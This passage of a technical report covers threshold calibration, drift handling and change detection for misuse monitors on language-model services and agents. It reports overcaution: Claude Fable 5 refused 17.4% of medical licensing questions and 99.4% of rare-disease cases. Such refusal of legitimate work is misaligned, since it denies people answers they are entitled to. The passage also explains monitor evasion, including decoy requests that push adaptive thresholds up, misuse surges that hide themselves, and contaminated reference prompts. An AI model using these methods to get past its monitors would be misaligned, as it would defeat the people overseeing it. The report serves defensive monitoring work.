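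Other updates damage the ranking itself, so moving the threshold can't restore what the monitor used to catch. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze four kinds of probe on two small open models and tested them after twelve kinds of update. The AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, but in only 1% to 3% after quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Probes for private information degraded most and probes for refusals least.

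The AUROC again understated the loss in detection. For Duan's probes of high-stakes requests, the median loss was 0.014 in AUROC but nearly 12 percentage points in detection at an FPR of 1%. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difference between fine-tuning and quantisation on another small model, where fine-tuning on refusals lowered the AUROC by 8 to 10 points and quantisation alone caused no comparable loss.

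Duan's probes lost far more ranking ability than Shire and Kim's did. This may be partly because Duan's used only the last token of each prompt, while Shire and Kim's averaged over many tokens. Duan recovered most of the loss by retraining probes on the updated models, so the models still contained the information, but in a form the old probes could no longer detect.

### Groups with much higher false positive rates

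The FPR of a service is an average over everyone who uses it:

overall FPR = sum over groups of (group's share of benign traffic × group's FPR)

Suppose 1% of benign conversations come from nurses, and the threshold flags 5% of those but only 0.05% of everyone else's. The overall false positive rate (FPR) is about 0.1%, which is on target. Yet a nurse's benign conversation is 100 times as likely to be flagged as anyone else's, and about half of all false alarms fall on nurses. If nurses grow to 2% of benign traffic, the overall FPR rises to about 0.15%, even though neither group's scores have changed.

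On Xiao's legitimate replies, the false positive rate varied widely by task. At the default threshold, DonkeyRail flagged none of Luna's 48 ordinary acknowledgments and two of its 48 paraphrases, but 37 of 48 replies to requests for a quotation and 31 of 48 to requests to reuse a template. If quotations and templates made up 2% of an office's email instead of half, the overall false positive rate would be about 3.5%, but about 70% of the quotation and template replies would still be flagged.

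A model update can also raise the false positive rate much more for one group of prompts than it does overall. When Shire and Kim replaced Phi-3-mini with its successor, the overall rate rose by 17%, but the probe flagged harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, more than twice as often as before.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports how a commercial model, which Anthropic released in June 2026, responded to standard test questions. Claude Fable 5 refused 17.4% of a set of medical licensing questions and 99.4% of a set of rare-disease cases. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, refused 0.4% of the first set and none of the second. Of the licensing questions Fable 5 refused, 92% tested basic science, compared with 45% of those it answered. The researchers could see only the outputs,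 so they couldn't establish the cause, and exam questions are a poor sample of everyday use. Still, the results show that a low average refusal rate would be a poor guide to how often a model refuses a biologist's questions.

The FPR alone can mislead when comparing languages. A monitor that gives low scores to everything in a language it handles badly will raise few false alarms there and miss most of the harm. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages and found that the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated when only false positives are counted. Each group's limit therefore needs to be paired with a measured detection rate. However, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a testing exercise in which safeguards outside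 English tended to lag only slightly, though this varied with the type of harm.

An operator can promise that no group's FPR will exceed 0.1%, but keeping that promise with a single threshold means missing more misuse. Suppose the nurses' benign scores average one standard deviation higher than everyone else's. The threshold has to rise from 3.09 to 4.09 to keep the nurses' FPR at 0.1%, and detection among all other users falls from 80% to 44%. Using the higher threshold only for nurses avoids most of that loss, but the operator then has to identify them, and anyone who can pass for a nurse gets the laxer check.

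Such a promise also needs far more data. Certifying a limit of 0.1% for one group at 95% confidence takes 2,995 independent benign conversations. To be 95% confident about 50 languages at once, an operator could allow each language's certification a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which takes 6,905 conversations per language, or about 345,000 in all. Many combinations of language and profession will never have that many. A reasonable compromise is to certify the overall rate, measure the rates of large groups separately, and use milder responses for groups too small to measure.

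### Users who adapt

Drift in benign traffic is undirected, but people who misuse a service have a reason to switch to methods the monitor misses. If half the harmful users a monitor used to flag switch to a method it can't detect, its detection rate halves. Testing the monitor on archived misuse will still give the old rate, because the archive contains the methods people used before they learned what got them flagged.

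The past miss rate therefore no longer predicts the future one, and the detection rate is not guaranteed even where the limit on false alarms still holds. A measured detection rate applies to the attacks used in the test, so an operator should report it with the date and type of those attacks.

The loss can also go unnoticed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) points out that a classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until someone labels new cases. Missed attacks are harder to notice than false alarms because successful attackers, unlike people interrupted by false alarms, have no reason to complain.

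### Broader training data and stronger judges

For benign traffic, these failures partly reflect narrow training data, and a monitor trained on more kinds of traffic would hold up somewhat better. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, thresholds set on one of the two collections of real users' prompts worked better on the other than thresholds set on Dolly did, though still imperfectly.

Adding attack examples had mixed results. The researchers replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with examples of the suffix attack and recalibrated. On Llama-3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the suffix attack and cut the average for the other families from 47% to under 10%. MTK compares prompts with a fixed set of references, so a monitor that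 learns in another way might not have these trade-offs. A developer who adds data for one attack still has to measure detection of all the others again.

A capable language model works better as a judge than simple rules do. In *StepShield* (2026), which tests monitors on the actions of rogue agents, a language-model judge caught 95.4% of the rogue cases at an FPR of 5.6%, while fixed rules caught 86% at an FPR of 78%. The judge's precision was about 60% in this test, where 8.1% of cases were rogue. At the running example's base rate of one in 100,000, only about one in 5,900 of the same judge's flags would be correct.

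A judge model can also become more or less strict while the cut-off stays the same. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) reports that language models checking reasoning for errors became more lenient when their prompt included an earlier audit and repair. The change was useful because false alarms fell several times further than detection did, but the models did not get detectably better at telling good reasoning from bad. They had in effect raised their own threshold for flagging an error. An operator who adds a user's history to a judge's prompt should expect to recalibrate the judge.

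Judges that reason before they answer can also fail by running out of tokens before they give a score. Leong found that three older reasoning models returned no valid scores when limited to 16 tokens, because the models used all 16 on hidden reasoning, and the software recorded a default score instead. One of them, OpenAI's o3, needed 46 tokens to score half of the benign prompts and 117 to score half of the harmful prompts with adversarial suffixes. A limit of 80 tokens would look adequate in a test on ordinary traffic but leave most of those attacks unscored. Leong couldn't tell whether the harmful prompts needed more tokens because they were harmful or because they were longer.

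A stronger system also doesn't necessarily serve every group better. Among the systems that Sabadin and colleagues tested, the more capable ones were better at telling harmful messages from harmless lookalikes in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and Hindi in Roman script, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew.

Even a judge that reads the text perfectly will make some errors when the right answer depends on information outside it. Xiao built 64 pairs of cases with identical text, where a policy not shown in the text allowed sharing a contact's details in one case and forbade it in the other. A judge that sees only the text must give both cases in a pair the same answer, so it gets one wrong.

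A better monitor does provide room for error. In the running example, raising d′ from 3.93 to 4.93 would let the operator move the threshold from 3.09 to 4.09 and still catch 80% of harmful conversations. If benign scores then rose by a full standard deviation, the FPR would reach 0.1% instead of 1.8%. An operator who instead uses the improvement to catch more misuse at the old FPR gets no such margin, because the effect of benign drift on the FPR doesn't depend on d′.

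## Thresholds that adjust themselves

When benign scores drift, an operator can recalibrate the threshold by hand or let it follow recent traffic automatically. A self-adjusting threshold can bring the false positive rate back to its target within hours. But most of these thresholds adjust using scores alone, so a surge of misuse raises them just as a rise in harmless scores would, and the monitor catches less.

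### Rolling quantiles

A rolling quantile applies the sorted-list method of calibration to a moving window of the last W scores, with each new score replacing the oldest. The threshold is the score that the target share of those scores exceeds. It is as reliable as a threshold from a calibration set of the same size while the window contains only benign traffic from an unchanging source, but it has no guarantee once traffic drifts.

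A longer window makes the threshold less noisy but slower to adjust. At a target FPR of 0.1%, a window of 100,000 scores leaves 100 above the threshold, for a relative error of about 10%. The service in the running example fills that window in 14 minutes, but an operator with 1,000 agent runs a day needs 100 days. If benign scores suddenly rise by half a standard deviation, the FPR jumps to 0.48%. It is still 0.17% when half the scores in the window have been replaced, and it returns to 0.1% only when all the scores from before the shift have been replaced.

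ADWIN, an algorithm that Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, chooses the length of the window from the data. It compares older and newer parts of the window and drops the older part when their averages differ by more than chance would explain. The window grows while traffic is stable and shrinks after a change. Because ADWIN compares averages, an operator would run it on something like the daily share of scores above a fixed level, then take the quantile of the scores from the days still in the window.

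### Tracking the quantile one case at a time

Quantile tracking needs no window. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, study the rule

q(t+1) = q(t) + η × (err(t) − α)

where q(t) is the threshold at case t, α is the target error rate and η is the step size. For a monitor, err(t) is 1 if the case is a false alarm and 0 if it is a benign case that passes. With α at 1% and η at 0.05, one false alarm raises the threshold by 0.0495 and each quiet benign case lowers it by 0.0005. The two movements balance when one benign case in 100 is a false alarm.

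The step size involves the same trade-off as the window length. If benign scores follow a stable bell curve, a step of 0.05 makes the threshold fluctuate by about 0.1 standard deviations, so the FPR typically varies between 0.8% and 1.3%. The rule corrects most of a small error within about 750 cases. Halving the step doubles that number and reduces the fluctuation by about 30%. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set the step to a tenth of the highest recent score.

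The rule's guarantee covers any sequence of scores, even one chosen by an adversary. If all scores lie between −b and b and the threshold starts at zero, then after T cases

|average of err − α| ≤ (b + η) / (η × T)

With scores between −5 and 5 and a step of 0.05, the right side is 101/T, so after 101,000 benign cases the average FPR must be within 0.1 percentage points of its target.

An operator can infer little from that about a particular hour. On a service with 200 benign agent runs an hour, the target allows two false alarms an hour, but the bound also permits about 100 extra at any time, and they could all fall in the same hour. The bound also doesn't require the monitor to flag the most suspicious cases. A threshold that swung between flagging everything and nothing could still produce the right average rate of false alarms. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024)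 proves that with a fixed step the method returns meaningless results infinitely often, even on stable data, and recommends steps that shrink over time. Shrinking steps make the threshold steadier, but an operator still has to decide how quickly it should respond to later drift.

Quantile tracking generalises adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced for forecasting. Their rule adjusts the target instead of the threshold:

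α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (α − err(t))

The threshold is then set so that a share α(t) of recent scores exceeds it. The long-run error rate again approaches α under any drift. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock market volatility, with a step γ of 0.005 and a target error rate of 10%. The error rate stayed near the target through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed setting failed.

The same step would work badly for a strict monitor. At a target FPR of 0.1%, one false alarm lowers α(t) from 0.1% to about −0.4%. No threshold can flag a negative share of traffic, so the rule sets the threshold to infinity, and the monitor flags nothing for about the next 800 cases. Tracking the threshold directly avoids this particular problem.

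Angelopoulos and colleagues also add two corrections from control engineering. One responds to the running total of past errors, and the other forecasts the next score's quantile from trends and seasons. A chatbot service could use the second to prepare for the start of a university term. In a bad ten-week stretch of forecasts of Covid-19 deaths in California, the full method's ranges missed the true count in three weeks, compared with eight for the original ranges. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several controllers with different settings, so the user doesn't have to choose one in advance.

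In forecasting, the true value becomes known a day or a month later without anyone having to label it, so the rule can count its errors. A monitor rarely gets that feedback, and Schirmer and colleagues list missing safety labels as an inherent difficulty of monitoring a language model as it runs. Without labels, an operator has to count every flag as an error, so the rule holds the rate of flags at α rather than the rate of false alarms.

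### Benign drift and a surge of misuse

Suppose an agent service handles 200 runs an hour. Benign scores follow a bell curve with average 0, harmful scores average 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Harmful runs are very rare at first. A threshold of 2.33 gives an FPR of 1%, or two false alarms an hour, and a detection rate of 75%.

The operator compares that fixed threshold with a rolling quantile over the last 1,000 runs and with quantile tracking at a step of 0.05. Both self-adjusting rules work without labels and update at the end of each hour. The figures are averages and leave out chance variation, which would be considerable because only ten scores in the window exceed the rolling threshold.

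In the first case, benign scores rise by half a standard deviation at the start of hour 1 and stay there. The table shows the false positive rate.

| Hour | Fixed threshold | Rolling quantile | Quantile tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 3.4% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 6 | 3.4% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

Both rules do what the operator wanted, but the correction raises the threshold to about 2.83. If harmful scores haven't risen too, the detection rate falls from 75% to 57%.

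In the second case, benign scores stay the same, but a criminal group starts using the service, and 10 of the 200 runs each hour are harmful. This table shows the detection rate.

| Hour | Fixed threshold | Rolling quantile | Quantile tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 63% | 62% |
| 3 | 75% | 45% | 52% |
| 4 | 75% | 32% | 45% |
| 5 | 75% | 25% | 40% |
| 6 | 75% | 20% | 36% |

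With the fixed threshold, flags jump from 2 an hour to more than 9 and stay there, which someone would notice. With the rolling quantile, they fall from 9.4 in the first hour back to 2.0 in the sixth, while four in five harmful runs pass unflagged. Under quantile tracking, the detection rate falls more slowly, to about 25% by hour 12. The operator can't use the flag count to distinguish harmful runs from benign drift, because benign drift also produces a jump followed by a return to 2.0.

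The eventual detection rate follows from simple arithmetic. A rule that flags 1% of traffic can catch at most a fifth of the misuse when 5% of traffic is harmful. In general,

detection rate ≤ flag rate / share of traffic that is harmful

This limit matters only when misuse is common relative to the flag rate. In the running example, a tenfold surge to 1,000 harmful conversations a day would lower detection from 80% to 79% under a rule that flags 0.1% of traffic. The risk is greater for small services and for thresholds that adjust to one customer's traffic, since a thief with a stolen key might send most of that customer's requests.

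An attacker can also raise the threshold deliberately. With a window of 100,000 scores and a target of 0.1%, about 100 decoy requests that outscore all benign traffic would use up all the flags the target allows. The monitor would flag the decoys and pass almost everything else. The attacker might lose some accounts, but the decoys don't have to accomplish anything else.

### Tests of the failure on language models

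Shire and Kim measured this effect on their guardrail probes. After a model update, they moved the threshold so that the same share of 1,000 unlabelled requests scored above it as before. When 1% of requests were harmful both before and after the update, this method kept the false positive rate within 10% of its target. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the detection rate dropped to between 20% and 32%, and at 25% it was below 7%.

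Recalibrating thresholds on unlabelled data had mixed results for detectors of hijacked agents, which follow instructions that an attacker has planted. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors in new task domains, using 200 unlabelled runs to reset each threshold so that the detector flagged the same share of runs as before. One detector's false positive rate fell from 50–72% to 22–31%. In a later analysis that assumed 2% of runs contained attacks, another detector caught only 12–27% of attacks.

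Labels prevent a surge from raising the threshold by mistake, but they don't make every change visible. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026), language models answered multiple-choice questions with a set of possible answers, and a set that left out the correct answer counted as a miss. When the questions shifted towards philosophy, a fixed threshold missed 48.6% of the time. A self-adjusting threshold with access to the correct answers missed only 10.7%, close to its 10% target. It did this by returning nearly nine of the ten options on average, so someone watching only the miss rate would have seen almost no change.

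Dubey and Huo suggest running a self-adjusting threshold alongside a fixed one that has its own alarm. An AI service can do this with little extra effort by keeping its old threshold running in the background and logging what that threshold would have flagged. In the example above, the background threshold would produce more than nine flags an hour throughout the surge, while the live one produced two.

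### Streaming extreme value thresholds

Another approach is to keep flagged cases out of the baseline. SPOT, a method that Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, designed for data such as network traffic, does this while updating a Pareto tail of the kind used for extrapolation. It starts with about 1,000 scores, treats the top 2% as the tail, and calculates a threshold for the chosen risk q. It then handles each new score in one of three ways:

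- If the score is above the threshold, SPOT flags it and leaves the tail unchanged.
- If the score is in the tail but below the threshold, SPOT adds it to the tail and recalculates the threshold.
- If the score is below the tail, SPOT only adds one to its count of ordinary scores.

SPOT's threshold gives approximately the requested risk if scores are independent and their distribution doesn't change. A second version, DSPOT, allows for drift by subtracting the average of the last d unflagged scores from each new score before applying the same steps. This corrects for a rising average but not for a change in spread.

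In a test on recorded internet traffic, researchers used SPOT to look for network scans in 50-millisecond windows. When they treated all traffic in a flagged window as suspicious, they detected 86% of the malicious traffic with a false positive rate below 4%. They had set q at 0.01%, but q is the risk per window, while the false positive rate is calculated over individual network connections.

DSPOT adapted poorly in a test on a satellite's magnetic field readings. For the first 8,000 minutes, the peaks rose above the trend, and afterwards they fell below it. The upper threshold then stayed too high because DSPOT keeps every peak it has added. Siffer and colleagues suggest keeping only the most recent peaks.

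Leaving out flagged cases protects the baseline from misuse that scores above the threshold, but misuse just below it still enters the tail and pushes the threshold up. Exclusion also removes the highest benign scores, which pushes the threshold down. If a rolling quantile drops everything it flags and sets each new threshold at the top 1% of what remains, the first threshold flags 1% of benign traffic, the second 2% and the tenth almost 10%. SPOT's threshold should drift less because SPOT fits a curve to a wider tail, and in simulations with stable scores it stayed close to the correct value.

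Excluding rejected readings from the baseline can also stop a monitor from accepting a genuine change. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that schedule machine maintenance. It compares each prediction of a machine's remaining life with earlier accepted predictions. If the correct prediction has changed, the monitor may reject it, keep its old reference and then reject the next one too. The monitor's threshold was calibrated for a 5% false alarm rate on separate readings, but it raised false alarms on 14% of clean readings from one group of engines.

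They solved this by replaying the whole monitor, including its rejections and updates, over complete histories of healthy operation and choosing the threshold from the results. On the full test data, the monitor raised false alarms on 2.7% of clean readings. This is a sensible way to calibrate any self-adjusting threshold, because the threshold affects which cases the monitor later learns from. The method requires at least 19 independent histories for a 5% false-alarm limit and 999 for a 0.1% limit.

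### Correcting for a changed base rate

The methods above follow the scores, but sometimes only the base rate has changed. If the monitor's output is a calibrated probability of harm, the operator can update it without retraining. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker gave the correction in 2002. If p is the old probability, π the old base rate and π′ the new one, the new probability is

p′ = p × (π′/π) / [p × (π′/π) + (1 − p) × (1 − π′)/(1 − π)]

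Suppose harm becomes ten times as common, rising from one conversation in 100,000 to one in 10,000. A conversation that had a 1% chance of being harmful now has a 9.2% chance. An operator that flags conversations above a fixed probability of harm will therefore flag more of them, which amounts to lowering the threshold on the raw score. A rolling quantile would raise that threshold.

The new base rate is usually unknown. Saerens and colleagues estimate it by correcting every probability with a first guess, averaging the results to get a better guess, and repeating until the number settles. A simpler estimate uses the monitor's flags:

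π′ = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Both estimates assume that harmful and benign scores keep their own distributions and only the mix changes. When harm is rare, even a small violation of this assumption can make the estimates badly wrong. In the running example, suppose benign drift raises the FPR from 0.1% to 0.11%, adding 1,000 false alarms a day. The formula still uses the old FPR, so the extra alarms raise its estimate to about 1,350 harmful conversations a day when there are still 100. If a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, an operator using the cost rule would then lower its threshold by 0.66 standard deviations, and false alarms would rise more than fivefold.

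The correction is suitable when harm is common enough to measure, such as among accounts a first check already flagged. For all traffic on a large service, the operator should take the base rate from reviewed cases.

### Limiting the share of false flags

Some operators care most about precision. Online false discovery control aims to limit the expected share of flags that are false across a stream. LORD, a method by Javanmard and Montanari, takes a p-value for each case, such as the conformal p-value of a new score, and flags the case if the p-value is below a changing limit, α(t). A common version sets these limits so that at every point

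sum of all α(t) so far ≤ target share × number of flags so far

with a small initial budget before the first flag. If a benign case has a chance of at most α(t) of getting a p-value below α(t), the left side is at least the expected number of false alarms. Each flag therefore earns a budget for later ones. With a target of 50%, it earns enough for half a false alarm. SAFFRON, a later method by Ramdas and colleagues, uses the large p-values to estimate how many cases are benign and avoids charging the budget for the rest. This gains little when nearly all traffic is benign.

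In the running example, a target of 50% produces about 27 correct flags and 27 false alarms a day if the budget is spread evenly. The p-value limit then averages about 0.00027%, and a conformal p-value that small requires more than 370,000 benign calibration cases. But if misuse becomes ten times as common, the rule adds budget for the extra correct flags, which lowers the threshold and raises the detection rate from 27% to about 52%.

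These methods fail badly when benign traffic drifts. A false alarm adds as much to the budget as a correct flag, because the method can't distinguish them. At a 50% target, if drift makes small benign p-values more than twice as common as they should be, each false alarm adds enough budget for more than one further false alarm, and the number of flags grows. If benign scores rise by half a standard deviation, p-values this far out in the tail become nearly ten times as common. Under the bell-curve model, the monitor would keep loosening its threshold until it flagged more than a quarter of benign traffic. An operator using LORD therefore needs fresh p-values and a firm upper limit on α(t).

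### Keeping misuse out of the baseline

The best protection is to adjust the threshold only on traffic that the operator has good reason to consider benign. In nine tests covering seven model updates, Shire and Kim re-scored 1,000 stored benign prompts and used the new scores to reset the threshold. The average FPR returned to within 2% of its target, and a surge in live misuse couldn't affect the threshold because live traffic wasn't used to set it. More elaborate repairs did worse. Rescaling the probe's inputs using live traffic that was 1% harmful left the FPR between 5 and 24 times its target.

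The threshold has to be calibrated on the current model's scores for the stored prompts. When Dubey and Huo replaced a language model with a weaker one, recalibrating on the new model kept the miss rate at 8.9%, while using the old model's scores let it rise to 15.4%. Stored prompts also can't show how benign users have changed, so recalibrating on them doesn't correct for shifts such as the start of a university term. For that, the operator needs recent traffic from a trusted source, such as established customers, who may not resemble other users.

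Contaminating a few reference prompts can defeat this defence. Shire and Kim replaced 10 of the 1,000 reference prompts with the highest-scoring harmful prompts. The threshold rose above the score of every benign prompt, and the probe then caught less than 2% of harmful prompts in all nine tests. Reading the highest-scoring reference prompts would expose an attack this crude, as it would with any calibration set.

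Limiting how fast a threshold can move gives people time to notice a problem. If the threshold in the agent example can rise by at most 0.1 standard deviations a day, the surge hardly affects detection on the first day, and after a week the detection rate is still 49%. The limit also means that benign drift takes five days to correct, which causes about 300 extra false alarms. It makes sense to restrict rises more tightly than falls, since a rise can hide misuse, but a fast fall can create more alerts than reviewers can handle.

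A ceiling is the highest threshold the rule may set, and it also works against patient attackers. With a ceiling of 2.83, the monitor can adjust to the benign drift in the example and still catch at least 57% of harmful runs. During the surge, flags stay at about six an hour instead of returning to two. The operator has to set the ceiling again after each model update.

With labels, quantile tracking can count only confirmed false alarms. Confirmed harmful cases then leave the threshold unchanged, so a surge in them no longer raises it. The operator needs to review only flagged cases, since almost all the others are benign. Reviewing every flag is realistic at two an hour but not at 10,000 a day. At that volume, the operator would have to review a random sample of flags.

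Late labels can cause the threshold to fall too far. Suppose reviewers take a day to label flagged runs, but the rule lowers the threshold immediately after each unflagged run. With 200 runs an hour and a step of 0.05, the threshold falls by about two standard deviations before the first confirmed false alarm can raise it. The monitor would then flag more than a third of benign runs. The rule should process flagged and unflagged runs with the same delay. Even then, a step of 0.05 would make the threshold swing widely, because each correction responds to an error from the day before. A step well below 0.01 would be safer.

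Labels from a judge model can supplement a small number of human labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many produced by a model. Suppose a judge labels 90% of the day's flags as false alarms. Reviewers check a random sample of 100 flags and find 80 false alarms, where the judge had found 90. The judge's rate was 10 percentage points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole day is 80%. This estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, but a better judge makes it more precise.

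Finally, a person can approve or reject each change the rule calculates, and should read a sample of the cases that would lose their flags before deciding. In the surge, the first change under quantile tracking would raise the threshold from 2.33 to 2.70. About half of the runs between those two values are harmful, so a reviewer who read 20 of them would almost certainly find harmful ones. After benign drift, nearly all the runs that would lose their flags are harmless. The reviewer should also sample cases above the new threshold, where an attacker's decoys would be.

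A large service can reasonably adjust its thresholds automatically within narrow limits, based on trusted benign traffic, and require approval for larger changes.

### Few published uses with language models

Few published studies in 2025 and 2026 used these methods to monitor language models or agents. Dubey and Huo tested their method on recorded model scores and multiple-choice questions, and Arunkumar and colleagues tested a narrow industrial agent. *When World Models Lie* (2026) applies adaptive conformal inference to safety analysis with world models, which predict the results of actions, but not to misuse detection. Shire and Kim came closest to monitoring a chatbot for misuse, but they reset the threshold once after an update instead of adjusting it continuously. None of these studies shows how a self-adjusting threshold performs over months of live traffic when users are trying to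 move it.

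## Detecting that something has changed, and how soon

A threshold on single scores can't reveal a small shift in overall traffic, because no single case looks unusual. To catch it, an operator needs a second kind of threshold, set on evidence that builds up over time. The simplest evidence is the daily count of flags. Suppose a service normally gets 100 flags a day with a standard deviation of 10, which is about what chance produces for a count of that size. Then the average rises to 110 and stays there. One day with 110 flags is ordinary, but a month averaging 110 flags a day would be very unlikely without a change.

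### CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page published the standard method in 1954. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up how far each day lies above normal:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the count on day t, in standard deviations above the normal average, so 110 flags gives an x of 1. The allowance k lowers the sum on ordinary days. The floor at zero prevents a quiet month from pushing the sum so low that it hides a later rise. The operator raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The allowance k is usually set to half the shift the operator wants to catch, so it is 0.5 for a rise of one standard deviation, and h is often set to 5.

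These invented counts show the ten days after the change, starting with S at zero.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 112 | 103 | 116 | 108 | 119 | 105 | 111 | 114 | 104 | 118 |
| S | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 6.0 |

The alarm comes on day 10, although no day had more than 119 flags. The sum was last at zero ten days before the alarm, so the operator should look first at what happened around then. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives a formula for estimating the new average, which here is 100 + 10 × (0.5 + 6.0/10), or 111 flags a day.

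### False alarms against delay

A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has changed. The average run length is the average time until a false alarm, and the detection delay is the time between a real change and the alarm. An operator wants a long run length and a short delay, but raising the alarm threshold h lengthens both.

The obvious alternative to CUSUM is a three-sigma rule, which raises an alarm on any day when the number of flags is more than three standard deviations from normal, here below 70 or above 130. The table gives the average number of days before each method raises an alarm, using figures from the same textbook. Both methods are two-sided, so they detect falls as well as rises. CUSUM uses a second sum to track downward deviations.

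| Average daily flags | Three-sigma rule | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | CUSUM with a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (no change) | 370 | 465 | 430 |
| 105 | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 110 | 44 | 10 | 6 |
| 120 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 130 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

CUSUM cuts the delay in detecting the rise to 110 from 44 days to 10 and has fewer false alarms. Watching only for rises doubles the average run length, to 931 days for CUSUM and 741 for the three-sigma rule, and hardly changes the delays.

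Tables from SAS, a maker of statistical software, show what h costs. These figures are for a one-sided CUSUM with a k of 0.5.

| h | Average run length, in days | Delay after a rise to 110, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 12.4 |

Each extra unit of h cuts the false alarm rate to just over a third of what it was and delays detection by only two days. This is a much better trade-off than a threshold on single scores offers, so an operator whose staff have begun to ignore change alarms should usually raise h.

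CUSUM takes longer than the three-sigma rule to detect a jump to 130 or more, so operators often run both. Running both shortens the two-sided run length to just over 200 days, but widening the single-day limit to 3.5 standard deviations recovers most of the loss. With the head start (last column of the first table), the sum begins at h/2 instead of zero. This is useful in the days after a model update or a repair, when a problem is more likely than usual.

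Run lengths vary widely, so a chart with an average run length of 465 days has a better than even chance of a false alarm within a year. The published figures assume that daily counts are independent and normally distributed, and that the operator knows the baseline exactly. If the real standard deviation is 15 instead of 10, the one-sided average run length falls from 931 days to about 72. If the operator estimates the baseline average from 30 days of data, a typical error is 1.8 flags, and an estimate that much too low reduces the average run length to about 220 days. It is worth replaying a year of past counts through the chart before relying on it.

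Repeating an ordinary significance test is a poor way to detect change, because every repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, compared methods for detecting when a language model used as a judge has changed how it scores. A test at the 5% level on a rolling window, repeated with every new observation, raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing changed, compared with 3% for a method designed for continuous checking.

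### What the optimality results assume

In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging a change detector by its worst-case delay, which is the average delay when the timing of the change and the data before it are as unfavourable as possible. He showed that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay when the required average run length before a false alarm is very long. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that no method with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay, whatever that run length is.

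Both results assume independent observations, an abrupt change, and known distributions before and after it. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *E-detectors* that the distribution after the change is typically unknown. A CUSUM tuned to a rise of 10 flags is not the best one for a rise of 5. In the SAS tables, setting k to 0.25 and h to 8 detects the smaller rise in 29 days instead of 38, but shortens the run length before a false alarm from 931 days to 737.

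The main alternative is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. It is easiest to compare with CUSUM when both use the likelihood ratio L(t), which is how much more probable the day's count is after the change than before it:

CUSUM: M(t) = L(t) × max(M(t−1), 1)

Shiryaev–Roberts: M(t) = L(t) × (M(t−1) + 1)

For a rise of one standard deviation, ln L(t) is x(t) − 0.5, so CUSUM in this form is the earlier sum on a different scale. It is also the sequential probability ratio test, restarted whenever the evidence falls back to nothing. CUSUM keeps the evidence for the most likely starting date, while Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the evidence for every possible one. Shiryaev–Roberts has strong optimality properties when false alarms must be very rare, though it isn't exactly optimal by Lorden's measure. An operator will usually gain more from a better baseline than from switching between CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts.

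### Betting that something has changed

Some methods don't require knowing the distribution of traffic before or after the change. They work like a gambler who bets every day that traffic has changed, at odds that are fair if it hasn't. No strategy can make money on average at fair odds, so large winnings are evidence of a change.

Conformal test martingales place these bets on conformal p-values, which rank each new score among earlier ones. If new cases resemble the old ones and the ranking breaks ties at random, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The gambler can multiply the running total by 1 + (½ − p) after each new score, so a p-value of 0.1 turns one unit into 1.4 and 0.9 turns it into 0.6. This factor averages 1 without a change, but if scores rise, small p-values become common and the total grows. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) uses a running total like this to decide when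 a model needs retraining. In one test, the total began to rise sharply soon after the change and reached about 10^70 times the original stake.

A single gambler may do badly when the change comes late, because it can lose most of its money during a long quiet period. The history used to compute p-values can also cause problems. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a betting method that monitors whether a model's predicted probabilities remain accurate. After a long stable period, the method learns the new pattern so slowly that the signal may fade before it raises an alarm.

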